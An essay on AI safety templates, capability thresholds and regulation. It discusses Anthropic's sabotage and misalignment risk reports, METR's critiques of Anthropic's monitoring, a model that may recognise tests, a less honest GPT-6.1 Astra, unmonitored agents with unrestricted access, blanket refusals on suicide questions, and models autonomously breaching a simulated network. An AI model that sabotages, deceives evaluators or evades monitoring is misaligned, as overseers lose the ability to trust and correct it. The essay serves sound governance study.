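The EU's AI Act requires more of developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, test the models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce risks to society at large, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (The Next Web, August 2026). Illinois has gone further on independent assessment, with a law that will require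 yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026).

The laws and the companies' frameworks sometimes define disasters differently. California counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, provided it is one of a few listed kinds, such as a cyberattack that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack of that kind causing $5 billion of damage would qualify in California but fall well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" in its everyday sense and leaves the legal definition to a separate document. OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes model reporting and critical safety incidents, two topics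 that closely match what these laws cover.

### One uneven model in all four schemes

A hypothetical model might code better than 92% of professional programmers, reason about as well as the median skilled adult, and be worse than 96% of people at remembering anything from one week to the next.

Suppose someone uses the Levels of AGI ladder to rate a model that forgets everything within a week, testing it on eight coding tasks, eight reasoning tasks and four long-term memory tasks. It reaches the Competent level on 16 of the 20, or 80%. If performing at a level on "most" tasks means more than half, the model is a Competent AGI, a level no public system had reached in 2023. If it means 90%, the model is not Competent. It might not even be Emerging, because an unskilled person would probably beat it on the four memory tasks, and the only level below that is "No AI". Requiring the ability to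 learn new skills could also rule the model out, since it can hardly be said to have learned something it forgets within a week.

The same model would rate differently under OpenAI's thresholds. Finding a serious software flaw may take only an afternoon, so a poor memory of the previous week would not prevent it. The High level in cybersecurity requires either whole attacks or the automated discovery and use of flaws, and an expert coder could well meet the second condition. OpenAI would then need safeguards before release, even if the model is at the bottom of the ladder on the strict reading. The model would probably not meet Anthropic's research threshold, because it could not replace a whole research staff and would speed up only their coding.

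A safety case would have to treat the two kinds of attack separately. An inability argument won't work for quick attacks, so the developer must rely on refusals and monitoring. The argument looks more promising for a break-in that takes a month, because the model keeps losing track of what it has already tried. Safety would then depend mostly on the model's weakest ability. Even if the model failed all 30 simulated break-ins, its true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, which may be too high for an attack that could shut down a hospital.

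A completed STREAM form would not directly cover any of these three abilities, because it concerns only chemical and biological tests. A large enough company should discuss the hacking risk in its report under California's law, but it would not have to rate the model's memory. Either document could be complete and accurate even if the company should not release the model.

The schemes diverge further if the company later gives the model a file for keeping notes from week to week. If this fixes the memory tasks, the model passes all 20 and becomes a Competent AGI on any reading of "most". The 30 failures no longer support the claim that it can't carry out long break-ins, because they came from a model without notes. OpenAI's framework would require a new assessment if the feature made the existing reports inapplicable. The old STREAM form would still accurately describe the version without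 notes, but nobody uses that version any more.

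## Do staged templates lead to better judgements?

Giving the hypothetical coder a notes file undermined its safety case and left its STREAM form describing a version nobody used. Someone who tried the new version for a week might have noticed the change without any form. Templates are therefore worth using only if people who use them usually judge better than people who don't. The evidence for this is limited to individual cases, because no company can release the same model twice, once with a template and once without.

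### What a fixed form adds

A fixed form makes results easier to compare. On Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both reached the same goal on every completed run, so a pass mark alone would not distinguish them. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If two companies had each tested one model on their own networks, nobody could have measured that difference.

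A staged template also lets people credit partial progress without calling it success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the three lower levels, but neither solved any challenge at the top level, Elite.

A company that sets its standard beforehand will also find it harder to lower the standard once it has a promising product. OpenAI defined Critical hacking ability in 2025, applied the definition to Astra a year later, and strengthened the model's defences. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed one level lower. The template cannot account for all of this improvement, because OpenAI had other reasons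 to safeguard a model so capable of hacking before selling it.

Finally, a template can set out what to do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI tightened security around Astra weeks before it confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. Acting before proof makes sense when the harm would be much larger than the cost of preventing it. If extra safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent an attack costing $1 billion, they are worth buying once the chance of that attack exceeds 1%.

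Anthropic practised carrying the burden of proof in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk of the company's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out on the same day. METR had seen drafts and asked for more evidence, and both documents changed as a result. METR could examine Anthropic's reasoning because the company had written out an argument, rather than relying on its executives' confidence that the models were safe.

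Many objections to templates apply only to particular designs. Someone who objects to templates in general has to show that even a well-designed one would fail, and that people would judge better without it.

### Abilities that arrive out of order

People who use a ladder tend to assume that a system reaches the lower levels first. On FrontierCyber, neither model did.

| Level of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
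|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on Medium or Hard ones. If the testers had required a model to solve half the Medium challenges before trying the Hard ones, they would not have learned that GPT-6 Astra could solve 39% of the Hard challenges.

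The differences between neighbouring levels may be due to chance, especially if each level has few challenges. The labels could also be wrong, but that would support the objection, since people who design a ladder have to guess what AI will find difficult.

Evaluators can fix this by testing every level separately and ordering the levels by how much harm they could lead to, regardless of the order in which systems reach them. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds come close to this, because each describes a danger and neither requires a model to have passed an easier test first. Among capability thresholds, the objection therefore applies only to badly designed ones.

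This problem is more serious for a ladder of general intelligence, which has to give a single level to a system that is expert at coding and very poor at remembering. The system's abilities are uneven whichever tests the designer chooses. The best the designer can do is publish the full ability profile beside the level, though the profile may make the level unnecessary.

### A test that was supposed to last

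AI capabilities can also advance faster than a template's stages can track. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the Institute spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

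The models had easier conditions than a real attacker would. Besides the missing defenders and the setup error, the network was small and had no cloud services, which most companies use. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on computer security, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can break into any well-defended organisation. It still advised companies to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

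A model can go from never succeeding at a break-in to always succeeding without a jump in its underlying skill, because a break-in, like an office task with 20 requirements, can fail at any one of many steps. A pass-or-fail form records the same result for a model that failed at the last step and one that never got started. Testers can get earlier warning by recording how far each failed run got.

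Developers can also set their warning level well below the dangerous one, but the right margin depends on how fast AI is improving. The Institute measures hacking ability partly by time horizon. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

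Suppose a company needs six months to prepare safeguards. If the horizon doubles every 8 months, a warning at 60% of the dangerous level gives the company enough time. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the same warning gives only three and a half months, and the company would have needed to set the warning at about 41%. CursDeGuvernare's Romanian report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* relays the Institute's statement that progress in 2026 beat its forecasts even though the Institute kept raising them.

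Fixed test conditions also go out of date. The February estimate allowed each attempt 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, so the model would probably have failed every time under the February limit. UK AISI has found that raising such limits changes both how capable models appear and how fast the best ones seem to be improving.

A template with wide margins, generous test budgets and an expiry date on every result would avoid much of this trouble, although no template can allow for an advance larger than its designers imagined. People working without a template would not have done better here, since the specialists who built the test were also surprised.

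### A threshold met by expectation

Applying a numerical threshold can still require a lot of judgement, as Anthropic's decision in November that AI had accelerated its progress enough to reach one shows. In August, the company reported that it had not reached the threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because its best task-based tests had saturated.

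Zinner reports that in early November, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the same filing, Anthropic admitted that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration straight away, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had read her colleagues' assessment of Anthropic and thought the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on the progress it expected.

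Better measurement would not have removed the disagreement. METR's best estimate was at the threshold, with wide uncertainty on both sides, so there was a roughly even chance that progress had at least doubled. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Someone would also still have had to decide whether a forecast counts.

There is a good argument for counting forecasts. Rodriguez explains that by the time Anthropic reached this point, it planned to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. A company that waits until it has measured a doubling may start such work too late. But forecasts are easier to adjust than measurements, and a company that wanted to postpone the decision could forecast a slowdown.

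A better template would require a forecast that outsiders can check later, such as "a 70% chance that progress over the next six months will be at least twice the old rate". It would also name the forecaster and the data they used. METR finds periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of a single model at release. Periodic assessments also suit this threshold better, because the threshold concerns the company's pace.

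Using any template requires judgement, but so does deciding without one. The threshold at least narrowed the argument between Cotra and Anthropic to whether progress had doubled, which is easier to settle than whether AI research had become "too fast".

A company can also rewrite a voluntary template. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that the pause Anthropic promised in 2023 was the only commitment in the original policy that could have stopped the company. Anthropic dropped the pause before any model triggered it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reads the replacement as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time and outsiders have to trust the company's intentions.

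This greatly weakens the argument that templates bind companies in advance. Anyone could see the retreat by comparing the two published versions, but publication did not prevent it. A law is harder for one company to rewrite. However, the existing state laws mostly require developers to publish and report, and few of their provisions would stop a release.

### A complete form with a weak argument

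A developer can fill in every part of a template and still make a poor case. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. In the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objects that the argument missed large accelerations that stop short of full automation. Neither of two steps in the argument covered such partial progress, and six months later an acceleration of that kind led Anthropic to declare its threshold met.

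METR's "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report" (October 2026) gave the next report a more mixed verdict. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

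Even when a conclusion is correct, the reason for it matters because some reasons stop holding over time. The argument that models are safe mainly because they can't do much weakens with each more capable model, whereas an argument based on good monitoring might last for several generations.

METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. That is a serious fault. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that the risk is low, and the company would report "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A report of "low" should then raise the reader's confidence only to about 83%. If the company would report "low" just 10% of the time when the risk is high, the same report should raise the reader's confidence to 97%. A template can help by having companies estimate how often their methods would catch a high risk, perhaps by testing those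 methods on models that researchers have deliberately made unsafe.

Evaluators can also complete a form badly by choosing the wrong measure. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* relays Anthropic's example of conversations about suicide. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a person in crisis who needed support or directions to human help. Better measures would fix this, though no form can guarantee an accurate result if the model recognises the test.

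METR could criticise Anthropic's reasoning in such detail only because Anthropic had written it down. The reports have also revealed embarrassing facts. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety filter for chemical and biological requests, according to rud.is. The contents list of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* includes an instance in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Without the reports, outsiders would probably have learned less, and learned it later, though journalists or whistleblowers might eventually have uncovered some of this.

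No template, however well designed, can give people the will to act on bad news. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest at how carelessly companies were building AI. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he says that people need to look beyond rules and laws to the culture of the companies. This is a reason to give the final decision to someone independent enough to say no, which would be just as necessary without a template.

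### Evidence from one use to the next

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that safety evidence about a general-purpose AI model in one use can seldom be reused for another, and they use policing to show why.

A facial recognition system does one job, so its error rate in one police force helps predict its error rate in another. A general-purpose model might both draft emails and summarise witness statements. There is no agreed standard for a correct summary, and a summary can omit the fact that mattered even if every sentence in it is true.

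Many official frameworks require extra scrutiny only for high-stakes uses, but Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can identify these in advance. For example, summarising an incident report looks like routine paperwork, but a supervisor may rely on the summary when deciding whether a vulnerable person needs protection.

Approval also goes out of date, because retraining can change a model's behaviour. Relins and Birks therefore hold that permission for one version is no evidence about its successors, but Anthropic argued in its 2025 sabotage report that its assessment would also apply to future models within a stated scope. Relins and Birks go slightly too far, since models that a company trains in similar ways often share weaknesses. But OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra less honest than the model before it, which is reason enough not to renew permission automatically.

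The usual remedy is to have a person check the output. Relins and Birks call this incoherent for many tasks police want to automate. An officer can verify a summary only by reading everything it covers, which takes up the time the tool was meant to save.

They are right about individual summaries, but a force can find out how reliable the tool is overall. Officers could fully recheck a random 5% of summaries and keep most of the time the tool saves. If 300 randomly chosen summaries contained no serious omissions, the force could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all summaries had one. That would not help a person whose summary did have a serious omission, and the result would apply only to that use and version of the tool. With ten uses and four model updates a year, the force would need 40 such samples a year, or 12,000 checked summaries.

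Despite these doubts, Relins and Birks propose what amounts to a staged template. Police would pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers had developed evaluation methods and gathered findings for the settings where it would be used. An independent body would decide when the evidence was good enough to permit use, and could suspend permission if the model changed.

But Relins and Birks also say that each deployment has to generate its own evidence under operational conditions, which a force can hardly do during a pause. One solution would be to run the model alongside staff for a few months without letting anyone act on its output.

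Their argument therefore supports templates that approve a particular version of a model for a particular use, rather than ones that approve the model in general. Any template would still require repeating the tests. A force that skipped the template would avoid the repeated testing, but it would know even less about the tool.

### Whether to wait for evidence

Pausing until the evidence arrives is one answer to a wider problem, which the first International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, called the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues return to it in the second edition. AI is improving quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

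Templates can add to the first danger. If a law written in 2025 had required developers to report scores on SWE-bench Verified, companies might still be running a test that OpenAI abandoned as faulty in February 2026. A law that requires developers to justify their choice of test would stay useful for longer, though regulators would find it harder to enforce.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy" (2025) that policy should be based on evidence and should help produce it, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers who look for faults.

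Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worry more about how people use calls for evidence. In "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025), they warn that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks. They point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, where demands for better evidence helped to delay regulation.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Casper and colleagues also want governments to begin with rules that bring evidence to light. They still differ on how much governments should do in the meantime, which depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. A company can benefit from not looking for harm if a regulator must prove it before acting. Requiring the company to prove safety gives it a reason to run tests, but also a reason to choose tests it is likely to pass. Putting the burden on the company therefore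 works well only if someone independent can challenge the tests, as METR did with Anthropic's reports.

Capability thresholds offer a middle course, in which limited evidence triggers limited measures. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August were one example. If the alarm had been false, OpenAI could have lifted them and lost a few weeks. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. It is reasonable to require much stronger evidence of safety before an irreversible step than evidence of danger before a temporary restriction.
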